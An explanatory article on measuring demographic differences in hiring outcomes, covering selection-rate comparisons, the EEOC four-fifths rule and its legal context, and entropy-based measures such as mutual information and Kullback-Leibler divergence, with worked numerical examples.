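# Measuring whether hiring outcomes differ by demographic group: selection rates, mutual information and divergence

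## Groups, outcomes and the table every measure starts from

Measures of group difference in hiring are statistics that summarise how hiring outcomes vary with applicants' demographic group. A candidate's group, written G, is the sex, race or combination of the two under which an analyst counts them. Employers and regulators use these measures to check selection procedures. Economists and sociologists use closely related ones to study how occupations divide between men and women, and computer scientists apply both kinds to software that screens or ranks applicants. All of these measures concern stratification, the degree to which knowing a candidate's group helps predict the outcome or the job the candidate gets.

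Hiring outcomes can differ between groups in two ways. An employer may hire from one group less often than from another, or may hire from both equally often but place their members in different jobs. A measure that detects only the first difference will be zero in the second case, however much the groups' jobs differ.

### The table of counts

Every measure uses the same data, a table of counts with groups as rows and outcomes as columns. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. It hires 40 people from A as engineers and 10 as support staff, and turns down the other 50. It hires 10 people from B as engineers and 40 as support staff, and turns down the other 50.

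| | Engineer | Support staff | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Group B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

Ordinary personnel records are enough to fill in such a table. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), small US employers may meet their record-keeping duty by noting each year how many people they hired for each job, by sex and where appropriate by race, and how many in each group applied. Subtracting hires from applicants gives the rejected column. Larger employers have also filed a yearly workforce report, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law. That report covers current employees and the jobs they hold, but leaves out rejected applicants. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026)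 reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement after 60 years.

The analyst has to decide what counts as an outcome before counting anything. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and later evaluation, and each stage has its own table. In the example, "rejected" combines people whom a filter removed on the first day with people who lost out at the final interview. The row totals also depend on who applied. If an advertisement reached few members of group B, the people it missed don't appear in the table, so the process can look even from application onwards despite very uneven recruitment.

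The totals along the edges, called the marginals, give the overall group shares (here half and half) and the overall outcome shares (a quarter engineers, a quarter support staff, half rejected). They don't determine how groups and outcomes combine. An employer who hired 25 engineers and 25 support staff from each group would produce the same marginals as the table above, and so would one who hired all 50 engineers from A and all 50 support staff from B. The information about stratification is in the interior cells, but the marginals also affect many measures, sometimes in ways that users do not expect.

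### Selection rates, job distributions and the make-up of a job

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. In the example it is 50/100, or 50%, for both groups. A group's job distribution is the share of its hires in each job class, written J. It is 80% engineers and 20% support staff for A, and 20% and 80% for B. The job distribution is computed over hires rather than applicants, so it doesn't depend on the selection rate. Although 80% of A's hires became engineers, only 40% of its applicants did, because that figure also depends on how many applicants were selected.

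The two quantities can vary separately. If the employer had instead hired 40 engineers and 40 support staff from A, and 10 of each from B, the selection rates would be 80% for A and 20% for B, but each group's hires would be split evenly between the two jobs. Access would then be very unequal, while placement would be equal. The original example is useful because A and B differ only in the jobs their members got.

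A job distribution is easy to confuse with the composition of a job, which is the share of its holders who come from each group. The job distribution divides a cell by the group's total number of hires, while the composition divides it by the job's total. The two generally differ, but they agree in the example (80% of A's hires are engineers, and 80% of engineers come from A) because the groups supply equal numbers of hires and the jobs are of equal size. *Consistent Segregation Metrics* (Kujundzic and Pieters, 2025) uses an invented labour market of 375 women and 190 men in two occupations. The larger occupation employs 360 of the women and 120 of the men, so its workforce is 75% female, but most men work there too (63%, compared with 96% of women). The 75% is less striking given that women make up 66% of the whole workforce.

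Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(group | job) = P(job | group) × P(group) / P(job)

Here P(group) is the group's share of all hires and P(job) is the job's share of all hires. Anyone who knows these marginals can convert one into the other. But part of the table may be missing when outsiders audit a system without its owner's cooperation, as in the audits Fabris and colleagues describe. An advertiser, for example, may learn the make-up of the audience an advertisement reached without learning who else was on the platform. The auditor can then compute each group's share of the selected but not its selection rate. A share of 30% might reflect a low rate in a large group or a high rate in a small one.

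The table does not rank the jobs, so swapping the labels "engineer" and "support staff" would leave the degree of stratification unchanged. Fabris and colleagues distinguish horizontal segregation, in which groups work in different sectors, from vertical segregation, in which they differ in their progress to leadership positions. If engineers at this employer earn twice what support staff earn, the split between A and B is an advantage for one group as well as a difference between them, but the counts do not include pay.

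### Demographic parity as independence

Demographic parity is the condition that the outcome is statistically independent of group. For a yes-or-no outcome this means equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) record several names for the same condition, including statistical parity, equal acceptance rate and group fairness. They also prove that it is equivalent to each group's share of the people selected matching its share of the applicant pool. Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of applicants and q_A and q_B the selection rates. Group A's share of those selected is q_A N_A / (q_A N_A + q_B N_B). Setting this equal to A's share of the pool, N_A / (N_A + N_B), and multiplying out leaves q_A N_B = q_B N_B, hence q_A = q_B. The steps are reversible, so a complaint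 that the hires do not mirror the applicants is equivalent to a complaint that the selection rates differ.

With more than two outcomes, independence requires this to hold in every column, so the count in each cell must equal its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For A's engineers that is 100 × 50 / 200 = 25, but the actual count is 40. The example has exact demographic parity when the outcomes are "hired" and "rejected", but not when they are "engineer", "support staff" and "rejected", because each of the four job cells is then off by 15 people. A claim that a hiring process "has parity" is therefore incomplete unless it names the outcomes.

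The choice of outcome also matters in practice. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that interpret images together with text, covers hiring, healthcare and legal decisions. Averaged over the models, the rates of adverse outcomes differed between groups by no more than 3.4 percentage points in any domain. But in 30.4% of hiring cases, the models also attached a role or status that the evidence did not support, and on that outcome the gap between groups was 6.7 points.

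### What a departure from parity shows

A departure from parity shows that outcome and group are associated in these records, but not why. The groups may have applied for different jobs, which the example table does not record, or they may differ in qualifications. In a small table, chance alone can produce a sizable departure. The employer may also be biased, but the counts alone are not enough to distinguish bias from the other explanations.

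Bargh and colleagues describe an invented bank that receives mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. If the bank's software approves 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in both groups, it approves 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The approval rates differ even though the software makes each kind of mistake equally often in the two groups. If the bank then adjusts the software to approve 30% of each group, while still approving 70% of those who would repay, the approval rates are equal, but the software now approves 10% of the experienced workers who would default and 26% of the young ones. Comparing approval rates therefore doesn't show whether the software treats the groups equally in the sense of making each kind of mistake equally often in both.

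Whenever the true rates differ between groups, no predictor can satisfy parity and also be right every time. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) restates the known bound that, under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. For the bank, that difference is 23 percentage points.

Measures that compare decisions with applicants' actual suitability have a weakness that is especially serious in hiring. A lender can observe whether a borrower repays, but the only evidence of an applicant's suitability is usually a manager's past judgment, and there is often no record at all for applicants the employer turned down. Bargh and colleagues therefore doubt that historical hiring data supply an objective standard of correctness, and they see it as an advantage of parity that it doesn't need one. However, a gap in selection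 rates only describes a difference between groups and doesn't explain it.

US law also distinguishes a gap in outcomes from a finding of discrimination. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm on grounds such as race or sex. Disparate impact arises when a seemingly neutral practice causes disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. An example is a rule that stockroom workers must be six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. Even in a disparate-impact case, an employer is not liable "based solely on a showing of a statistical disparity". The claimant must identify the practice that causes the difference and show that the difference is substantial. The EEOC's guide to whether it is substantial is the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates. The employer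 may then argue that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer's need, such as providing step stools.

Differences in placement also raise the problem of what to compare them with. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed to the high share of nonwhite employees in the unskilled cannery jobs and their low share in the other, mostly skilled, jobs. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough by itself to establish even a preliminary case of disparate impact. The proper comparison was generally between the make-up of the jobs in dispute and that of the qualified population in the relevant labour market. Open Casebook's *APIs shape federal employment law in the Court and Congress*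 recounts how the ruling set off a lobbying campaign that contributed to civil rights legislation in 1991. The same objection applies to groups A and B. Their 80–20 and 20–80 split compares two job classes, and the table does not show how many members of each group could have done, or wanted, the engineering work.

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had concluded the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. That opinion does not amend Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, or remove private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

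### Entropy

Several of the measures rest on entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity log₂(1/p) is large for a rare outcome and zero for a certain one, so it works as a measure of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

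A fair coin has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, because tails, though much more surprising than heads, is rare. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is greatest when all of them are equally likely.

Now draw one of the 200 applicants at random. The outcome is "engineer" with probability ¼, "support staff" with probability ¼ and "rejected" with probability ½, which gives ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. This has a concrete reading as a number of yes-or-no questions. Ask first whether the employer rejected the applicant. Half the time the answer is yes and the matter is settled; otherwise one more question, "engineer?", settles it. The average is one and a half questions. (With less convenient probabilities the correspondence is exact only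 as a long-run limit, over many applicants taken together.)

Of the 1.5 bits, 1 bit comes from whether the applicant was hired. The other 0.5 comes from which job a hired applicant got, which carries 1 bit but applies to only half of the applicants.

Knowing the group changes only the second part. Selection is still an even chance in both groups, so its entropy is still 1 bit. The jobs of A's hires follow an 80–20 distribution, whose entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits, down from 1. This drop is the mutual information between group and job among those hired. B's 20–80 distribution also has an entropy of 0.722 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on which job each probability belongs to. Entropy alone therefore would not reveal the difference between the groups.

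## Comparing selection rates: difference, ratio, odds ratio and shortfall

When the only outcomes are "selected" and "rejected", a group's row in the table of counts reduces to one number, its selection rate. Four measures compare two such rates. Write q₁ for the rate of the most selected group, q₂ for the rate of another group, and N₂ for the number of applicants in that other group. Then:

rate difference = q₁ − q₂

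impact ratio = q₂ / q₁

odds ratio = [q₂ / (1 − q₂)] / [q₁ / (1 − q₁)]

shortfall = N₂ × (q₁ − q₂)

The rate difference is how many percentage points lower the second group's selection rate is than the first group's. The impact ratio is the second group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Odds are the number of people selected for each person rejected, so a selection rate of 60% means odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The shortfall is how many more people from the second group the employer would have selected at the first group's rate. When the two groups' rates are equal, the difference and the shortfall are zero, and both ratios are 1.

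The shortfall is how many more people from a group would be hired at the most selected group's rate. When the number of jobs is fixed, it can be about twice the number of jobs that would change hands if the rates were equal. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the rates are 60% and 45%. The shortfall is 15 people, but hiring them would raise the total from 105 to 120. If the employer has only 105 places, equal rates would be 52.5%, so the second group would gain seven or eight jobs and the first would lose as many.

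Three pairs of rates show how much the measures can differ. The rejection ratio in the table is the second group's rejection rate divided by the first group's.

| Selection rates | Rate difference | Impact ratio | Rejection ratio | Odds ratio | Shortfall per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 0.75 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 150 |
| 12% and 9% | 3 points | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 30 |
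| 96% and 84% | 12 points | 0.875 | 4.00 | 0.22 | 120 |

The rate difference is largest for selection rates of 60% and 45%, while the odds ratio shows by far the largest disparity for 96% and 84%. The impact ratio is lowest for two pairs, 60% and 45% and 12% and 9%. It is the same for both because the second group gets a quarter fewer selections than it would at the higher rate. But an applicant from that group loses 15 chances in 100 when the rates are 60% and 45%, and 3 in 100 when they are 12% and 9%.

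### The four-fifths rule

US regulators based their rule on the impact ratio. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted in August 1978. The Supreme Court had announced the disparate-impact principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) but had not specified how large a difference had to be to count. By the end of 1976 the federal agencies had produced two different sets of guidelines, according to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, and the new text was meant to unify them. A California state commission had already put the 80% figure in its own guidelines in 1972.

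The EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010) sets out the rule, which is in section 4D of the Guidelines. If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the enforcement agencies "will generally" regard that as evidence of adverse impact, and if it is above four-fifths, they generally will not. Under the same section, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants.

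The exceptions for recruitment exist because a group's selection rate is its number of hires divided by its number of applicants. An employer who recruits heavily from a minority group may attract many more applicants than it can hire, which lowers that group's rate. An employer with a reputation for turning the group away may receive few applications from it and hire a large enough share of them to pass the test.

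The EEOC's 1979 follow-up document, *Questions & Answers*, gives the calculation in four steps: work out each group's selection rate, find the highest, divide the other rates by it, and check whether any result is below 80%. In its example, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. The shortfall, which the document does not calculate, is 12 people. The agencies describe the rule as a rule of thumb for "keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies", not a legal definition. They say that it does not tolerate discrimination of up to 20%, because a difference of any size may involve unlawful discrimination, and that the ratio supports only an initial inference.

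The four-fifths rule allows a larger gap in percentage points when the highest selection rate is higher. If the highest rate is 12%, another group fails the rule when its rate is below 9.6%, a gap of more than 2.4 points. If the highest rate is 96%, another group fails when its rate is below 76.8%, a gap of more than 19.2 points. This is why the 3-point gap in the table fails the rule and the 12-point gap passes.

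### Selections and rejections

At rates of 96% and 84% the employer passes the rule comfortably, yet rejects the second group four times as often as the first. Both statements are correct, and the algebra shows how. For a gap of d between the rates,

impact ratio = 1 − d / q₁

rejection ratio = 1 + d / (1 − q₁)

If an employer selects 96% of one group and 84% of another, the 12-point gap is an eighth of the first group's selection rate but three times its rejection rate. When an employer selects nearly everyone, groups can therefore have similar selection rates but very different rejection rates, in relative terms. With a highest selection rate of 96%, the employer could reject another group almost six times as often and still pass the four-fifths threshold. When an employer selects few people, it can fail the threshold even though rejection rates are similar. Selection rates of 12% and 9%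 give an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold, but the rejection rates are 88% and 91%.

This problem arises in the agencies' own example. The EEOC supposes that an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and the impact ratio is about 0.94. The agencies would still treat the screen as having an adverse impact, because the figures come from a large sample and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. In effect, the agencies switched from the ratio of selection rates to the ratio of rejection rates, and section 4D sets no threshold for the latter.

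Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that anyone computing the ratio has to decide which outcome is the good one, since swapping "yes" and "no" generally gives a different value. They also write, mistakenly, that the swap turns the ratio into its reciprocal. For selection rates of 96% and 84%, the impact ratio is 0.875 and its reciprocal is 1.14, but the ratio of rejection rates is 4. The odds ratio does become its reciprocal when the outcomes are swapped. It equals the impact ratio divided by the rejection ratio, so in this example it changes from 0.875/4, or 0.22, to 4/0.875, or 4.57. For the rate difference, the swap changes only the sign.

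The odds ratio is symmetric, but people easily misread it as a ratio of selection rates. If the two groups' selection rates are 96% and 84%, the odds ratio is 0.22, but members of the second group have 87.5% of the first group's chance of selection. When selection is rare, the two figures are close (0.73 and 0.75 for rates of 12% and 9%), so a reader used to low selection rates may confuse them. The rejection ratio is usually easier to interpret for a procedure that screens out only a few people, such as a background check, and the impact ratio is usually easier for a job that few applicants get.

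Unlike the other measures, the impact ratio can be multiplied across the stages of a hiring process, provided the same two groups are compared throughout. If each of three stages has a ratio of 0.9, each passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 and fails. Under the Guidelines, the agencies start with the whole process for each job, which they called the "bottom line", and normally examine the separate stages only if the total shows an adverse impact. They can therefore miss an employer that uses a written test that excludes many minority applicants and has no connection with the job, but makes up the numbers by hiring generously among those who pass. The EEOC records that employees' representatives objected in 1978 that the right to equal opportunity belongs to individuals, so hiring some members of a minority does not excuse discrimination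 against others. The agencies left the legal question open and defended the bottom line as a choice about where to direct their enforcement effort.

### The size of the pool

Of the four measures, only the shortfall depends on how many people applied. Rates of 20% and 15% give an impact ratio of 0.75 whether the second group has 20 applicants or 2,000, but the shortfall is one person in the smaller pool and 100 in the larger.

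The EEOC uses the smaller pool to show where the rule should not apply. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. If it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the selection rate would have been higher for Black applicants, at 20% compared with just under 19% for white applicants. The agencies say that they would not assume an adverse impact from such numbers unless the lower rate continued over time. The shortfall shows that the gap amounts to one hire, which the ratio of 0.75 does not show, even without calculating how often chance would produce a gap of that size.

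In a large pool, the shortfall can be considerable even when every impact ratio passes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million job applications that 3.4 million people made between 2018 and 2022, all scored by the company pymetrics from the applicants' play in online games. Across all positions combined, which can hide differences at individual positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90. About 567,000 applicants reported that they were Asian and 120,000 that they were Black. Counting one application per person, the shortfall relative to white applicants is roughly 28,000 recommendations for Asian applicants and 7,000 for Black applicants, even though the ratio is slightly worse for Black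 applicants.

The ratio measures how a group's members fared on average, while the shortfall measures how many people the difference affected. Neither is the right figure in general, and a regulator choosing which of two employers to investigate might reasonably want both.

### More than two groups

With several groups, the analyst has to choose what to compare each rate with. The Guidelines use the highest rate. In the EEOC's example, the hiring rates are 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the Hispanic ratio is exactly four-fifths and only the American Indian ratio is below it. If the employer had hired 61% of white applicants and the same number of Hispanic applicants, the Hispanic ratio would have been 0.79, which would have indicated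 adverse impact.

Many computer scientists use the majority group as the reference instead. This makes no difference as long as the majority is also the most selected group. But suppose an employer hires 50% of the majority group, 65% of a smaller group and 42% of a third. Measured against the majority, the third group's ratio is 0.84, and no group's ratio falls below the threshold. Measured against the most selected group, the third group's ratio is 0.65 and the majority's is 0.77, so the rule indicates adverse impact for both. Watkins and colleagues propose returning to the original reference by dividing every group's rate by the highest one and using the lowest result as the summary.

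That repair is unreliable when the most selected group is tiny. If an employer with 200 applicants hires four of the five from one group and half of everyone else, the reference rate is 80% and every other group has a ratio of 0.63. If it had hired three of the five, the ratio would be 0.83. One person's outcome can therefore change the finding for the 195 people in the other groups. The Guidelines require calculations only for groups that make up at least about 2% of the labour force or the applicants, but this group would still count because five people are 2.5% of the applicants. A minimum count protects against this problem better than a minimum share does. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed individual positions, they included only those for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

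Combining sex with race makes the groups smaller still. The EEOC tells employers to compare men with women and the racial and ethnic groups with one another, but sees no obligation to compare, say, Black women with white men. Its reason is that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on either sex or on any race is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That may often be true, but the arithmetic does not guarantee it. Take an employer with 100 applicants from each of four subgroups:

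| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 hired | 40 hired | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 40 hired | 60 hired | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Men and women are selected at the same rate, as are Black and white applicants, so every ratio the rule requires is 1. But Black men and white women are each selected at 0.67 times the rate of the most selected subgroups. The agencies acknowledged that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination, and they require records that would reveal such exclusion.

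Subgroups are often too small to compare reliably. The Guidelines' five racial and ethnic categories become ten when an analyst splits them by sex. If 3% of 200 applicants are American Indian, that is six people, of whom perhaps three are women, and each woman hired moves their selection rate by 33 points. An analyst who calculates a ratio for every subgroup will find alarming values that rest on one or two people, but ignoring subgroups can miss a pattern like the one in the table. Reporting the counts and the shortfall next to each ratio at least lets a reader tell these cases apart.

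### A rule of thumb mistaken for the law

Watkins and colleagues object less to the four-fifths rule than to how computer scientists adapted it. They trace the problem to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined "disparate impact" as a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 or less. This definition loses several distinctions in the Guidelines. It treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, rather than as something certain agencies would "generally" regard as evidence. It also extends a rule about employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, reduces several racial and ethnic groups to two, and uses the majority as the comparison group instead of the group with the highest rate.

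On their account, a court first has to settle the comparison population, which was the issue in *Wards Cove*. For women firefighters serving Brooklyn, this could be the borough or the whole of New York City, and some claimants have lost by choosing too broad a population. The court then needs a suitable statistical test, which it gives more weight than the four-fifths rule, before it considers the employer's defense. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

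The confusion has spread to software. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven tools for measuring bias in algorithms, which together had at least 600,000 downloads by February 2022. Six of them suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called four-fifths "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas also applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other quantities, including false positive rates, to which the Guidelines never applied the four-fifths rule. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, but the researchers found a user who had adopted the 80% figure from a rival tool. They also warn that if unfairness is defined as a ratio below 0.8, adjusting the data until the ratio rises seems to be a cure.

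The case for a simple threshold is older than these tools. When the agencies sought comments on the Guidelines, some employers and professionals wanted a test of statistical significance instead of the four-fifths rule, while some civil rights groups thought the rule permitted some unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and its partner agencies rejected both positions. They replied that most employers do not hire enough people for most jobs to make significance the main test, and that courts had found adverse impact without it. The EEOC added that in a small sample even a large real difference is unlikely to be statistically significant. By contrast, a personnel office can calculate a ratio from its own records.

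These arguments support using the rule to decide where to look. They give much less support to using it to certify that hiring is fair, because the ratio can be above 0.8 even when one group is rejected at four times the rate of another, the shortfall is large, or a subgroup fares much worse than the results for the groups it combines would suggest. The agencies' exceptions allow for some of this, but a programmer who reduces the rule to one line of code leaves them out. The EEOC now plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

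### Equal rates in different jobs

If groups A and B each have 100 applicants and 50 hires, the rate difference and the shortfall are both zero, and the impact ratio and the odds ratio are both 1. These values stay the same if we count rejections instead of selections or switch the reference group.

Under the Guidelines, the analyst would calculate rates for each job separately. If all 200 people had applied for both jobs, the selection rates for engineering would be 40% for A and 10% for B, an impact ratio of 0.25. The rates for support staff would be the same with the groups reversed. Engineering would favor A and support staff would favor B, so the two results do not combine into a single selection-rate gap.

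## Mutual information between group and job

Detecting the difference between A and B requires comparing the groups' whole distributions of outcomes, not just one rate from each, and mutual information does this. It is the average number of bits by which knowing a person's group reduces the uncertainty about their outcome, and it works for any number of groups and jobs.

### Three formulas for the same quantity

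Take only the 100 people whom the employer hired. Let P(g) be group g's share of them, H(J) the entropy of the job distribution of all hires, and H(J | g) the entropy of the job distribution within group g. With Σ standing for a sum over the groups, mutual information is

I(G; J) = H(J) − Σ P(g) × H(J | g)

For these hires, the entropy falls from 1 bit overall to 0.722 bits within each group, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

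The same number comes from comparing each group's job distribution with the overall one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(j) × log₂[P(j) / Q(j)]

Here the sum runs over jobs. The divergence is the extra surprise, per person, for someone who expects Q when the truth is P. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, it generally changes if P and Q swap places, and it is infinite if P includes a job to which Q gives no weight. Mutual information is the average divergence of the groups from the whole:

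I(G; J) = Σ P(g) × D(jobs in g ‖ jobs overall)

For group A the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits. It is the same for B, and so is the average. No term can be infinite, because the overall distribution includes every job that any group holds. (Another name for this average is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the groups' job distributions, weighted by group size.)

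The remaining formula compares the whole table with the table that independence would produce:

I(G; J) = Σ P(g, j) × log₂[P(g, j) / (P(g) × P(j))]

This sum has one term per cell. If group and job were independent, each of the four cells would hold 25% of the hires, but two hold 40% and two hold 10%. Each larger cell adds 0.4 × log₂(1.6) = 0.271 bits and each smaller one subtracts 0.132 bits, so the total is again 0.278 bits. The total is never negative, even though individual terms can be.

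The formulas agree because P(g, j) equals P(g) × P(j | g). Substituting this into the last formula turns the fraction into P(j | g) / P(j), which gives the average divergence. The logarithm of that fraction is log₂[1/P(j)] minus log₂[1/P(j | g)]. Averaged over all hires, the first term is H(J) and the second is the average entropy within groups.

Knowing each hire's job would let someone guess the person's group correctly 80 times in 100, compared with 50 times without that knowledge, yet the table's mutual information is only 0.278 bits. Mutual information is low for moderate differences because, when the gap between groups is small, it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Selection rates of 60% and 45% fail the four-fifths rule but give only 0.016 bits if the two groups are equally large.

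### Counting rejection as an outcome

Among all 200 applicants, the entropy is 1.5 bits overall and 1.361 bits within each group. The mutual information is the difference, 0.139 bits, which is exactly half the figure for those hired.

The chain rule explains why. It allows an analyst to divide an outcome into successive questions and add up the information in each, counting a later question only for the people to whom it applies. Here the questions are whether the employer selected the applicant and, if so, for which job:

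I(G; outcome) = I(G; selection) + P(selected) × I(G; job among those selected)

Selection contributes zero because the two selection rates are equal. The employer selected half of the applicants, so the total is 0 + 0.5 × 0.278 = 0.139.

If an employer selects 80% of A and 20% of B but divides each group's hires equally between the two jobs, all of the mutual information comes from selection instead of placement. The total is 0.278 bits, twice as large as in the original example, because the 80–20 split now affects all 200 applicants instead of the 100 hires.

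The figure for all applicants therefore shrinks as the share of applicants hired falls. If each group had 1,000 applicants instead of 100, and the same 50 hires, the placement term would be 0.05 × 0.278, or 0.014 bits, even though each group's hires would be split across jobs exactly as before. For an employer that hires few of its applicants, reporting the two terms separately is more informative than reporting their sum.

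### Bounds and symmetry

Mutual information is zero when group and outcome are independent. It can't exceed the smaller of the group entropy and the outcome entropy. Among the hires in the example, group and job each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the maximum is 1 bit. The employer could reach it by hiring all 50 engineers from A and all 50 support staff from B.

Mutual information is also symmetric. Engineers are 80% A and support staff are 80% B, so knowing a hire's job reduces uncertainty about the person's group by 0.278 bits, and knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the job by the same amount. The two reductions are equal for every table, even when the groups' distributions across jobs look very different from the jobs' group compositions. Economists who study segregation distinguish evenness, the similarity of the groups' distributions across jobs or schools, from representativeness,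 the similarity of each job's or school's make-up to that of the whole population. Many indices measure one or the other, but mutual information gives the same value for both.

### What each job contributes

Because mutual information is symmetric, an analyst can also calculate it by adding up a contribution from each job. *A Defense of an Entropy Based Index of Multigroup Segregation* (Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, 2008) gives each occupation an index, the divergence of its sex composition from that of the whole workforce, and weights it by the occupation's share of workers. Among the 200 applicants in the example, engineers and support staff each contribute ¼ × 0.278 = 0.07 bits. The rejected applicants contribute nothing, since half of them come from each group.

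Mora and Ruiz-Castillo reject the alternative of weighting all occupations equally. They follow England, who argued in 1981 that an index should rise when the most segregated occupations grow, because more people then do segregated work.

A small occupation can contribute most of the mutual information. In Kujundzic and Pieters's invented labour market, the mutual information between sex and occupation is 0.131 bits. The larger occupation has 85% of the workers but contributes only 16% of this, because its proportion of women is fairly close to that of the whole workforce. The smaller one, with 15 women and 70 men, contributes the other 84%.

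These contributions show where the imbalance lies, but each also depends on who is hired for the other jobs. Suppose the employer in the original example hires 40 more support staff, all from B. The engineers are the same 50 people, but the divergence of their make-up from that of all hires rises from 0.278 to 0.594 bits because A's share of all hires falls from 50% to 36%. *Entropy-Based Segregation Indices* (Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, 2010) therefore warns against treating one school's contribution to a city's segregation as a property of that school alone. The same caution applies to holding one department responsible for its contribution to an employer's total.

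### From school segregation to axioms

The measure entered segregation research through the study of schools. *A note on the measurement of racial integration of schools* (Theil and Finizza, 1971) applied entropy to the racial make-up of public schools in Chicago. The basic method subtracts the average racial entropy of a district's schools from the racial entropy of the whole district. The difference is the mutual information between race and school, although Theil became better known for a version that divides it by the district's entropy.

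For a long time, Theil's measures were two among many indices. Frankel and Volij, in *Measuring Segregation*, tried to settle the choice by listing axioms, conditions that a reasonable measure should satisfy. They proved that only the ranking of school systems by mutual information satisfies them all. Theil's normalised index violates two of the axioms. The published version, *Measuring school segregation* (Frankel and Volij, 2011), again derives mutual information from axioms about rankings alone.

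Mora and Ruiz-Castillo list eight axioms from a 2008 draft of this work. Several are hard to dispute. Doubling every count in the table or renaming the groups should not change the ranking, and small changes in the data should not cause jumps. Another axiom covers splitting a school in two. Lasso de la Vega and Volij (2013), in *Segregation, Informativeness and Lorenz Dominance*, explain the idea using neighbourhoods. Splitting a neighbourhood raises segregation if the parts differ in ethnic make-up, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

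Two independence conditions and an axiom about dividing groups are easier to dispute. An index satisfies all three if total segregation exactly equals segregation between clusters plus the population-weighted average of segregation within them, both for clusters of schools and for clusters of groups. An analyst who wants to break down a total this way has a strong reason to use mutual information, but one who only wants a single number for a single table has less reason to accept these three axioms. Since the axioms concern how an index ranks tables, they do not favor mutual information over, say, its square, which ranks all tables in the same order.

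Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte (2026), in *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition*, ask what conditions would make each of the three formulas the only choice. They take the uniqueness theorems from other mathematicians, and their own contribution is to work out what those conditions mean for segregation.

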